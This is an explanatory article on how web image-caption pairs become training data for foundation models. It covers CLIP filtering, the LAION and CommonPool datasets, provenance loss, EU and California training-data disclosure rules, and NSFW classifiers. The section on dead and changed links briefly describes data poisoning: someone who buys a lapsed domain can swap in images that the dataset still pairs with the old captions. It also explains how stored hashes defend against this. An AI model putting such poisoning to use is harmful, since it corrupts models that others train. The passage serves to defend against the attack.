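# Sensitive content, provenance and bias in the web data used to train foundation models

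## How web images and captions become training data

Foundation models are large machine-learning models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Those that recognise, describe or generate pictures learn largely from image-text pairs, each consisting of an image and a piece of text that accompanied it on the web. A model may process billions of these pairs during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Dataset builders use programs to collect pairs at that scale, so the data includes pornography, private photographs, copyrighted work and common stereotypes along with sunsets and product shots. The builders then have to rely on more programs to remove what they do not want.

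For earlier computer vision datasets such as MS-COCO and Visual Genome, crowds of workers labelled the pictures by hand, which gave good labels but only about 100,000 training photos each. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) instead used text that already accompanied images on the web. They drew up 500,000 search queries, mostly from words and names common in English Wikipedia, and looked for images whose text contained one of them. They took up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query, for a total of 400 million.

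Researchers call such data "unannotated", meaning that nobody looked at the picture in order to write down what it shows. The image still has a label of sorts, because the web page's author attached text to it for their own reasons. This is usually the alt-text, a short description in the page's code. Checking the result by eye is not feasible. Buschek and Thorp calculated in *Models All The Way Down* that a person who looked at each image in the LAION-5B dataset for one second, eight hours a day and five days a week, would need 781 years.

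### One photograph's route

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop photographs a customer next to a red touring bike and puts the picture on the shop's website. The page's code contains the image file's address and alt-text, "Customer with red touring bike". A browser displays that text if the picture fails to load, a screen reader reads it aloud to a blind visitor, and a search engine may use it to index the page.

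Some weeks later a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, reaches the shop's site. The crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. A recent snapshot holds around 300 terabytes of data from some 3 billion pages, according to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). The archived page contains the photograph's address and alt-text, which are all a dataset builder needs to begin.

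The next steps depend on the dataset, and those for CommonPool are the best documented. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built it for *DataComp* so that researchers could compare ways of filtering data. They extracted every image address with a nonempty alt-text from the Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, then deleted repeats of the same address and text. This left about 88 billion candidates, which they shuffled before trying to download roughly 40 billion. The bicycle photograph therefore had a little less than an even chance of being selected for download. Only 16.8 billion downloads succeeded. If the shop had closed its website in the meantime, the photograph's download would have failed.

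Gadre and colleagues then filtered the pairs for safety. One program scored the alt-text for obscene, sexual or threatening language, and another scored the image for explicit content. Together they removed about 19% of the pairs, leaving 13.6 billion. The researchers then removed images that nearly duplicated those in their test sets, because a model trained on them would get misleadingly high test scores. This left 13.1 billion pairs, from which they drew 12.8 billion at random. A face detector also recorded where faces appear in the images so that the download program can blur them.

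CommonPool is a table. Each row contains an image's address, its alt-text, its dimensions, a fingerprint of the file and some scores, while the image stays on its original website. Anyone who wants the images has to run a script that downloads them from those sites. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that every user of CommonPool is therefore also a web scraper, and they counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its sister datasets.

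The last step before training is CLIP filtering, which removes pairs whose text does not match the image closely enough, as measured by a model called CLIP. CommonPool is released without this step, and users decide whether to apply it. LAION, the German nonprofit behind LAION-5B, applied it before publication. Its volunteers and researchers detected the language of each alt-text, downloaded the images, dropped any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, removed duplicates, and then ran the CLIP filter. They mostly tagged sexual images rather than removing them. LAION's classifier marked 3% of LAION-5B as unsafe, whereas CommonPool's filters rejected 19%. These figures do not show that one crawl was cleaner than the other, because LAION took its measurement after CLIP filtering, with a different classifier and on images alone.

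Dataset builders filter image-caption pairs for fit because much alt-text is poor. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text had something useless like "blank". Commerce shapes much of the rest. Buschek and Thorp traced about 155 million pairs in LAION-5B to Pinterest, 140 million to Shopify, a platform for online shops, and 72 million to SlidePlayer, which hosts slide presentations. Shopify's sellers often write alt-text to climb in search rankings, so it may not describe the image, and SlidePlayer seems to fill it in automatically from the words on the slide.

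### CLIP and the similarity threshold

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on their 400 million image-text pairs. The model has two halves, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Both lists have the same length, so a program can compare a picture directly with a sentence.

The training task is a matching game. The program takes 32,768 pairs at once, separates the images from the captions, and asks which belongs to which. Any image could go with any caption, so there are just over a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are real. Training adjusts both halves of the model until real pairings score high and false ones low. More exactly, for each image the program turns the similarity scores s₁, s₂, … with all N captions in the batch into probabilities. The probability it gives to the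 true caption, number k, is

p = exp(sₖ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(s_N/τ))

where τ, the "temperature", sets how sharply small differences in score count. The penalty is −log p, which is near zero when the model is confident and right. The program does the same for each caption choosing among the images, and averages the two penalties. Radford and colleagues had first tried to make a model predict the words of each caption. Matching whole captions proved far cheaper: it learned to recognise ImageNet's categories (ImageNet is a standard test of image classification) with about a quarter of the training that even their simplest word-predicting version needed.

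The score in all this is cosine similarity. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies their lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the squares. The result is between −1 and 1, and it is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions.

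Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. The bicycle photograph has the embedding (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3. The caption "Customer with red touring bike" has the embedding (−3, 4, 0), whose length is 5. The top line of the formula is −3 + 8 + 0 = 5, so the similarity is 5 / (3 × 5) = 0.33. This is above the threshold of 0.28, so the filter keeps the pair. The caption "Free shipping this week" has the embedding (−4, 3, 0), also of length 5. With the same photograph, the top line is −4 + 6 + 0 = 2 and the similarity is 2 / 15 = 0.13, so the filter removes the pair.

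CLIP rarely gives high scores, so a threshold of 0.28 is less lax than it sounds on a scale that ends at 1. Buschek and Thorp found only 22,645 images above 0.5 in all of LAION-5B, and the top scores tended to go to pictures of printed words that the alt-text repeated. Most pairs scored close to the threshold. About 937 million, 16% of the dataset, were within 0.01 of it, and a slightly higher threshold would have removed them. No theory determines the right value. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) chose 0.3 for the earlier LAION-400M dataset after looking at examples.

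Filtering by CLIP score improves the models, at least by the usual tests. Gadre and colleagues trained the same CLIP architecture with the same amount of computing on different selections from CommonPool. The model trained on all 12.8 billion pairs classified 72.3% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, and the one trained on the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores classified 76.4% correctly. Adding a second filter, which keeps images resembling ImageNet's own, reduced the set to 1.4 billion pairs and raised accuracy to 79.2%. Part of that last gain is unsurprising because the second filter favors images like those in the test, but the average over 38 tests also rose, from 62.1% to 66.3%. These scores don't measure whose pictures the CLIP filter removes, and it does not treat all groups of people alike.

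### The public datasets and the models trained on them

CLIP can only score how well a picture and a text match. A text-to-image model learns from the same pairs to make new pictures. In the common method, diffusion, the training program adds random noise to the bicycle photograph and gives the model the noisy version along with the alt-text. The model estimates the noise, and the program compares this estimate with the noise it added, corrects the model slightly, and moves on to the next pair. The caption helps because it is easier to tell the noise from the photograph when the text says that the photograph shows a red touring bike. After training on enough pairs, the model can start from pure noise and a user's request and remove the noise in steps until a picture is left. *Out of the Black Forest* describes this process for the Flux.1 family of generators. What such a model produces for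 "bike", "nurse" or "beautiful" depends heavily on which pictures people on the web attached those words to.

OpenAI published CLIP but did not release the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it. To provide an open equivalent, LAION released LAION-400M in 2021 and LAION-5B a year later. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion pairs: 2.32 billion with English text, 2.26 billion with text in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion with text whose language the software could not identify, often product or place names. The CLIP filter had removed around 90% of the 50 billion images LAION started with. CommonPool followed in 2023.

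| | LAION-400M | LAION-5B | CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Image-text pairs | about 400 million | 5.85 billion | 12.8 billion |
| CLIP filtering | before release | before release | after release, by the user |
| CLIP threshold | 0.3 | 0.28 for English, 0.26 for the rest | top 30% in the standard recipe: 0.281 with a smaller CLIP model, 0.243 with a larger one |
| Sexual images | tags only | tags only | removal where the filter caught them |

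Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B for academic research only and warned against using it in products without carefully studying the resulting models, but companies used it anyway. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained it on the English part of LAION-5B and on two selections from the full set, one chosen for high resolution and one for visual appeal. Google trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, and Hong and colleagues report that Midjourney's makers also disclosed training on LAION data. These disclosures concern early versions of the products. No comparable list exists for CommonPool, since few companies now name their datasets.

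LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher found that it contained links to child abuse images, and later replaced it with a cleaned version of 5.5 billion image-caption pairs (LAION, 2024). Researchers still use the LAION datasets widely, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes them as the most common open substitute for OpenAI's unreleased data.

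### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, written after Google launched Gemini 3 that November, found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had offered only very brief descriptions, but many more summaries had appeared by the time enforcement started in August 2026.

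OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than a billion training images for a model that reads pictures and answers in text. OpenAI crawled images together with their captions and alt-text, so the basic method of 2021 is still in use. The company names Common Crawl as a source of text. It also acknowledges using image-text datasets made by others but doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether they include LAION's or CommonPool's links. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* is no more specific about the data behind the company's image generator, mentioning the public internet, partners, users and human trainers.

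Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is vaguer still. The company confirms that it used more than a billion images and that its sources included public datasets, licensed material and crawlers, but it does not name the datasets. It gives its most relevant domains as ".com, .org, and .net" and withholds its crawlers' names, citing confidentiality.

In its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX generators, states that neither it nor anyone acting for it used crawlers for FLUX 3, and that much of the data came from suppliers under confidential agreements. It does not state whether those suppliers had crawled the web. The company also lists no "large" public dataset, which the form defines as one that exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used to train the model. Taken literally,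 this answer implies at least 34 public image datasets, but the company names only one example, Egocentric-100K.

Meta is more specific about data from its own platforms. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) states that the company trained its generator Muse Image partly on public Instagram and Facebook posts. For the websites Meta crawled, the summary refers readers to a page for web developers.

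The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, collects and grades these documents. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* covers 80 summaries and another 46 models that, according to the group's preliminary analysis, need a summary but have none that it could find. The 46 include Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2 and several FLUX.2 models. Among image models with summaries, Midjourney got a D for transparency, Muse Image a C and Bria AI's FIBO a B+.

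California has required documentation of training data since January 2026, though the statute sets out no specific penalty, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The software company Databricks' *California AB 2013 Disclosure* shows that a usable disclosure can be short. It lists the source of the ImageAI generator's data as about 550 million images licensed from contributors to the stock-photo agency Shutterstock. A developer with a billion crawled images could not list every site so briefly, but the European form requires only the most relevant domains. Buschek and Thorp were able to name the three largest domains in LAION-5B because LAION had published its links.

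## What provenance means when a dataset is a list of links

Provenance is the record of where an item came from, who made it, who appears in it and how it reached the dataset. A full record for the photograph of the customer with the red touring bike would give the shop's page and the crawl date, name the shop owner and the customer, and list every copy and filter between the shop's website and the training run. CommonPool's row for the photograph would contain almost none of this.

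Provenance is easily confused with licence, consent and documentation. A licence is a rights holder's permission to use a work on certain terms. Consent is the agreement of a person whom the use affects, who here could be the shop owner or the customer. Documentation is whatever the dataset's builders wrote down about it. A dataset can have any one of the four without the others. A newspaper may know the photographer, date and place of every print in its archive and still have no right to let anyone train on them. An agency may sell a developer the right to train on a batch of pictures but deliver the files without names or dates. The customer may tell the shop owner that any use is fine, including AI, without either of them writing it down.

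CommonPool has documentation and a licence, but neither helps the customer. Hong and colleagues quote a candid warning in the documentation that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", but the warning doesn't identify anyone whose data is included. The licence, CC-BY-4.0, allows commercial use, but it covers only the table of links and captions, not the linked content.

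The same confusion arises in music generation. A table in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) codes the training data of music systems, and 43 of its 105 rows have only the code for undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data. The tutorial warns that even the more informative codes describe the available documentation and don't guarantee that the musicians consented or were paid.

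### From the person pictured to the model's user

Hong and colleagues distinguish eleven roles between a picture's origin and its eventual use, and one person or group can fill several. The bicycle shop's owner took the photograph, so probably owns the copyright, and also uploaded it. Gadre and colleagues compiled CommonPool and also annotated it, since they ran the program that marked the faces. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, distributes the table. The last roles belong to the people who use a finished model and the people it makes decisions about, such as job applicants whom a company screens with it. Neither group has to appear in the training data.

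Each handover loses some information:

| Handover | What passes on | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to shop owner | the photograph | the customer's name and what they agreed to, unless someone wrote it down |
| Shop owner to website | the file and its alt-text | usually the photographer's name and the purpose of the picture |
| Website to Common Crawl | a dated copy of the page | any later correction or deletion |
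| Common Crawl to dataset builder | the image's address and alt-text | the page's address, the date, and the text and notices around the picture |
| Dataset builder to model developer | the table of links | the pictures, which the developer has to fetch again |
| Model developer to model user | a trained model | every record of individual pictures |

The loss of provenance between Common Crawl and the dataset is the easiest to avoid, because the archive already has each page's address and date in machine-readable form. The image's address is a poor substitute for the page's, since many shops keep their pictures on a platform's servers and the address may not contain the shop's name. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), an audit of CommonPool, recommends that future releases include the page on which each sample appeared. For 12.8 billion rows at about 100 characters per address, this would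 add about 1.3 terabytes before compression, which is small compared with the size of the pictures.

The web page an image came from matters because owners state restrictions in different places. The audit checked image metadata, copyright notices and watermarks, among others, and each method found a different set of samples, with very little overlap. A downloaded image keeps its watermark but not a notice at the foot of the page. Missing source information also makes it harder to act on child abuse images. Amazon reported finding such images in its training data, but its reports didn't include their sources.

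### Dead links, changed pictures and surviving copies

Releasing links instead of pictures keeps a dataset small and leaves the pictures with the websites that host them. It also lets the dataset's builders disclaim responsibility. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own leaked medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's creators replied that removal was up to the hosting website, since LAION's curators "are not hosting any of these images".

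The reply has some merit. If the customer persuades the shop to delete the bicycle photograph, anyone who later runs the download script gets an error, whereas someone would have to delete the photograph separately from a dataset of stored pictures. But copies that people downloaded earlier are unaffected.

Links also stop working when nobody has asked for a deletion. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy of the dataset collected in September 2022, about a year after its release. The copy contained 375,689,394 pairs, or 90.7% of the original, so more than 38 million were missing. Some of these may be missing because a site was slow or blocked the download program, rather than because the link was dead.

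Girrbach and colleagues considered the pictures still available sufficient for general findings, which is reasonable for averages over hundreds of millions of pictures. It is less reassuring for anyone interested in a particular picture or a small group, since links probably do not break at random. Links to closed shops and deleted personal pages break first. Two developers who download "LAION-400M" a year apart will also train on different pictures, and an auditor who comes after them can examine only the pictures that are still online.

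A working link may lead to a different image from the original. The shop might redesign its site and put a picture of a helmet at the old address, and the dataset would still pair it with "Customer with red touring bike". Or the shop might close and let its domain name lapse, and whoever buys the name could put any picture there. Researchers call it data poisoning when an attacker plants false samples to corrupt the models that train on them.

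Withdrawing a list of links does not remove the copies that others have already downloaded. When LAION withdrew LAION-5B, it also took down the derived datasets that it knew of and urged everyone else to delete or clean their copies, but it could not force them to. The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, made cleaning easier because anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete the rows that are missing from the new one. There are tens of millions of these rows and nearly all are harmless, so the comparison does not reveal which few linked to suspected abuse images.

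This works as long as the old copy still has the original addresses or fingerprints. It does not change a model that has already been trained. LAION's deletions also did not by themselves change CommonPool, which its builders say overlaps substantially with LAION-5B.

### What a fingerprint adds

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash or fingerprint. MD5, one of the functions LAION used, produces 32 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one pixel of an image gives, in practice, a different one. LAION calculated hashes for LAION-5B's images in early 2023, after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied how attackers might poison such datasets. The fingerprint in each row of CommonPool's table is also a hash.

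If the hash is stored beside the link, a download program can calculate the hash of each file it downloads and discard the file if the two differ, so the helmet never gets the bicycle's caption. Hashes also let a dataset's builders remove known illegal files without opening them. If the bicycle shop's owner still has the file from the website, they can calculate its hash and look for it in the table, even after the website has moved.

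A hash describes a file as it was when someone calculated the hash, so a picture swapped before then passes as the original. It cannot recover a picture that is no longer online. Checking hashes also rejects some usable pictures. If a website compresses its photographs to load faster, they look the same to visitors but fail the check. A hash also doesn't record who took a photograph, who is in it, or whether either of them consented.

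### A reposted photograph

Suppose a stranger copies the bicycle photograph from the shop's website, uploads it to a free wallpaper site and ticks the box for "public domain". A crawler then visits that site, and a dataset builder who records more than CommonPool's did stores the page address, date, uploader's username and licence for the picture. This appears to be one of the best-documented rows in the dataset, and every entry matches what the page displayed.

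The licence is invalid because the stranger had no rights to grant. The shop owner gave no permission, and the customer knows nothing about it. The row has documentation and an apparent licence, but it meets little of the definition of provenance. It gives the picture's most recent location instead of its origin, names the wrong maker, leaves out the person pictured and starts the picture's history partway through.

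The example also suggests that a provenance record should state who made each claim and when, and leave open whether the claim is right. The false entry "This picture is in the public domain" could be replaced with "The wallpaper site displayed a public-domain notice on 3 May", which remains true after someone discovers the fraud.

A program could sometimes detect that a stranger has reposted a shop's picture on a wallpaper site. If the file is unchanged and both copies are in the dataset, the two rows have the same hash and conflicting terms, which is a good reason to set both aside. Gadre and colleagues began by deleting repeated pairs of address and text, so copies of one picture at different addresses could remain in the table. If the stranger crops the picture, the hashes differ. Comparing embeddings might still show that the pictures are nearly the same, but not which came first. The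 dates in the web archive would not settle that either, because the crawler may have reached the wallpaper site before the shop's.

### Datasheets and audits

A datasheet is a set of answers to standard questions about a dataset: why its builders made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018 and named them after the sheets that come with electronic components. CommonPool's warning about sensitive data comes from its datasheet. A datasheet helps people decide whether to use a dataset, but it describes the whole collection, so it doesn't help anyone find the customer.

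*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of documentation on Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, which documents a model as a datasheet documents a dataset.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, checks what other people have written about their datasets. Its 2023 audit traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and the licences they did list had error rates above 50%. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Initiative's work as evidence that missing or ambiguous metadata undermines legal compliance and reproducible research.

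The Initiative later extended its audits to speech and video, covering nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had a restrictive licence, yet over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets was under terms that barred commercial use. Whoever repackages the material labels it more permissively than the source did, as the stranger on the wallpaper site did with one photograph.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, drew on the Initiative's library of hand-labelled datasets. It kept a dataset only if the Initiative's audit had found an open licence and the original sources were all recognised public-domain ones. Requiring both is sensible, since whoever repackaged the data might have invented the licence. But the method depends on people reading the records of one dataset at a time, and nobody can do that for each of the billions of pictures in an image-text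 dataset. A single label for the whole dataset would be meaningless, because the pictures come from millions of websites.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses provenance records to establish which datasets were eligible for training, and cryptographic proofs to show which batches the developer actually used, without publishing the data. This would be a real improvement on taking a company's word. But a proof can only be as good as the provenance record behind it, so it would certify the wallpaper site's copy as readily as the shop's.

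### The European summary of training content

In the European Commission's template for these summaries, providers state how much material of each type they used in very broad bands. For images, the bands are under a million, a million to a billion, and over a billion. Providers describe their sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, crawled material, user data and synthetic data. The last part covers how they honoured opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal content.

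The required detail varies with the source. Providers must name and link to large public datasets. For crawled data, they must name their crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. For commercially licensed data, providers need only state that they have some and what type it is. They must name other private datasets only if they are already publicly known.

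The Commission asks so little about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the contracts. This is reasonable for a photographer who signed one, but the customer in the photograph signed nothing. In this case the template accepts a licence in place of provenance information, even though the Commission lists the people described in data among those the summaries should help.

The form does not address how to treat a dataset that is a list of links. Its domain list covers only what the provider crawled or had crawled, and excludes public datasets that someone else compiled. A developer who trains on CommonPool uses a dataset that someone else compiled, but downloads the images from the websites itself. If this counts as using a public dataset, the developer names CommonPool instead of listing the domains.

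The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. It does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works, and the AI Office, which enforces the rules, will not check whether a given work was in the data. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain that is not on the list. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the AI Office for accepting broad ranges instead of the precise figures Open Future had proposed.

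Companies were slow to publish their summaries. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five in an exhaustive search, none from a major provider. That March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any. The count reached 39 in early August, when enforcement began. It has since roughly doubled and now includes summaries from all three companies.

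The number of public summaries grew faster than their quality improved. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most listed Common Crawl without the version, so an outsider could not look up which pages it contained. Several summaries were also very hard to find.

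AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, and the image models usually do worse on usefulness. In its current list, OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 has a C+ and a C, and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro has a C and a D. Two models do better on usefulness than on transparency: Adobe's Firefly, with a C+ and a B+, and Bria AI's FIBO, with an A+ for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues score usefulness by how easy a summary is to obtain and understand, so even FIBO's A+ doesn't mean that anyone can trace a single picture in its training data.

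The AI Office can now demand documents and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AIAL cites press reports that the office is investigating compliance with the summary requirement.

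Through amendments, the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, but enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on schedule. The original law gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, as the early generators trained on LAION's links were. They may also leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, if they explain why.

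### California's law and the proposal in Congress

California's documentation law, AB 2013, covers generative AI released since the start of 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), developers must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contains personal information or protected works, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when it was collected. The statute requires a "high-level summary" but does not define how detailed it must be.

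Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law just before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law compels speech, which would violate the First Amendment unless the state can meet the most demanding constitutional test. It also argues that the law is too vague and that even a partial account of its sources would show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual disclosures about a product, subject to a less demanding test, and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to publish.

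On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about these systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so the law remains in force for now.

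If the law requires as little as California maintains, the summaries can hardly reveal a trade secret, but artists can't learn much from them either. Requiring enough detail to be useful to artists would make xAI's objection more serious. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and the statute doesn't set a clear limit.

The CLEAR Act, a federal bill, would go much further. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, introduced it on 10 February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026), developers would have to notify the Register of Copyrights of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. The Register would put the notices in a public database. The bill would also cover models already on the market and impose civil penalties,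 though it would not require developers to license the works. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

This is the only one of these measures aimed at individual works, but for web images the handovers have lost the information it would need. A developer with a billion links does not know who made each picture. It could file the links, which would help a photographer who remembers the image's address. If it tried to identify the makers instead, it would copy the wallpaper site's false claim into a government database. The customer would get little either way, because the bill concerns copyrighted works and not the people who appear in them.

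### Looking for one photograph

Suppose the customer wants to know whether a certain image generator learned from the bicycle photograph. They might learn from the European summary that the developer used over a billion images, some of them crawled. Even a correctly completed summary would probably not list a small shop's domain, since it contributes too little to reach the top 10%. If the shop keeps its pictures on Shopify's servers, the summary might list Shopify's domain, but LAION-5B alone contains some 140 million Shopify pairs, so the listing would hardly narrow the search.

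The dates are more helpful, because a photograph that went online after the developer stopped collecting data cannot be in the dataset. Summaries at this level can sometimes rule a picture out, but they cannot show that it was used. The shop's owner could also ask the developer whether it scraped the shop's domain, but the developer is free not to answer, and a "yes" would not show which pictures it took.

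Outsiders can trace a photograph more easily in the much-criticised public datasets than in private ones. Anyone with the LAION-5B or CommonPool table can search it for the photograph's address, and for its hash where the table includes one. A match proves that the photograph was on the list, but only the developer has the records to show whether it was successfully downloaded and kept after filtering.

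A model's output can sometimes show what it was trained on. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave Stable Diffusion and Imagen captions from the training data and got back pictures almost identical to the training images. If a generator did this with the bicycle photograph, the customer could be fairly sure that the model had been trained on it, but wouldn't know whether the developer got it from the shop or the wallpaper site.

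Making a dataset searchable puts the privacy of the people in it at risk. LAION-5B's creators promoted a search tool partly so that people could find their own pictures and ask for their removal, but Hong and colleagues point out that the same tool lets a stranger collect personal information about someone else. The tool's public website is no longer accessible, though anyone can still run the code. Searching only by hash would reveal less, since the searcher must already have the file, but it would miss cropped copies of a photograph.

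## Sensitive content and the filters that look for it

A dataset builder who doesn't know where a picture came from has to judge it by its pixels and caption. Most safety filters look for material that is "not safe for work" (NSFW), a phrase that began as a warning not to open a link in the office. NSFW is a poor technical category because it covers at least five different things.

Pornography is material made to arouse. Nudity is an unclothed body, whatever the purpose. A sexualised image presents someone as a sexual object through pose, framing or context, even if the person is fully dressed. Violence covers injury and cruelty. A hateful caption attacks people for their race, religion, gender or a similar trait, and it can accompany any kind of picture.

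A photograph of a woman breastfeeding may contain some nudity but is not pornography. A filter that responds to bare skin will remove it, and a model trained on the remaining data may be worse at illustrating a leaflet for new parents. Renaissance nudes are harder to classify because painters meant some of them to be erotic, and that intention isn't visible in the image.

A surgeon's photograph of a breast after an operation could set off filters for both nudity and gore. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) mentions medical nudity among the edge cases where early versions of the image generator broke the company's content policy. A rule against such images may suit a public chatbot, but it would hinder anyone building a model for dermatologists.

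An image with nothing sensitive in it can still be harmful when paired with its caption. For example, a photograph of a woman waiting for a bus may have a caption that insults her in sexual terms. A model trained on enough such pairs may come to associate women with the insult, and a filter that checks only images will let all of these pairs through.

Sexualised pictures of clothed people are probably the hardest to define. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) lists "explicit sexualization" and "over-sexualization" as separate policy violations but doesn't define either. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the company's image generator often blocked requests for ordinary advertising pictures of bikinis and lingerie. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but online shops are among the largest sources of web image data, and many of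 them sell swimwear.

Scoring each kind of material separately avoids some of this confusion. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's free moderation model accepts text and images, and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category. A developer can then block gore and keep nudes, or the reverse. LAION, by contrast, gave each image in LAION-5B a single NSFW score.

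### From embedding to score

An NSFW classifier is a model that scores how likely an image or text is to be unsafe. Builders of web datasets often base their image classifiers on CLIP because they have already computed a CLIP embedding for every image, and the classifier can use that embedding as input instead of the pixels.

In the simplest version, the program multiplies each number in the embedding u by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

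z = w · u + b

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that pictures people labelled unsafe score close to 1 and the others score close to 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are (1, −1, −1) and b is zero. The photograph of the customer with the red touring bike has the embedding (1, 2, 2), so z is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 and the score is 0.05. Three other pictures might come out like this:

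| Picture | Embedding | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family on a beach | (2, 2, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Woman breastfeeding | (2, 2, −1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Pornographic photograph | (2, −1, −2) | 5 | 0.99 |

The filter uses a threshold to turn these scores into decisions. At 0.5 it removes both the breastfeeding photograph and the pornographic one, and at 0.8 it removes only the pornographic one. But if another pornographic picture scores 0.7, no threshold can remove it and keep the breastfeeding photograph. Moving the threshold only changes which mistakes the filter makes, so making fewer mistakes overall would require a better classifier.

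LAION's classifier for LAION-5B works from CLIP embeddings. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues report in *Into the LAION's Den* that LAION recommended a threshold of 0.5 and found that the classifier was right about 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled images. That figure is weak evidence that the classifier works well, because in a dataset where 3% of the images are explicit, a program that marked every image safe would be right 97% of the time.

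A CLIP embedding also summarises the whole picture, so a small offensive area can get lost in a harmless scene. OpenAI had this problem when it built a classifier to check DALL·E 3's output for "racy" images, its term for nudity and sexual content. The classifier combines a CLIP image encoder, which training leaves unchanged, with a small model that turns the embedding into a score. The first version caught one of 64 offensive test images, many of which were offensive only in a small region.

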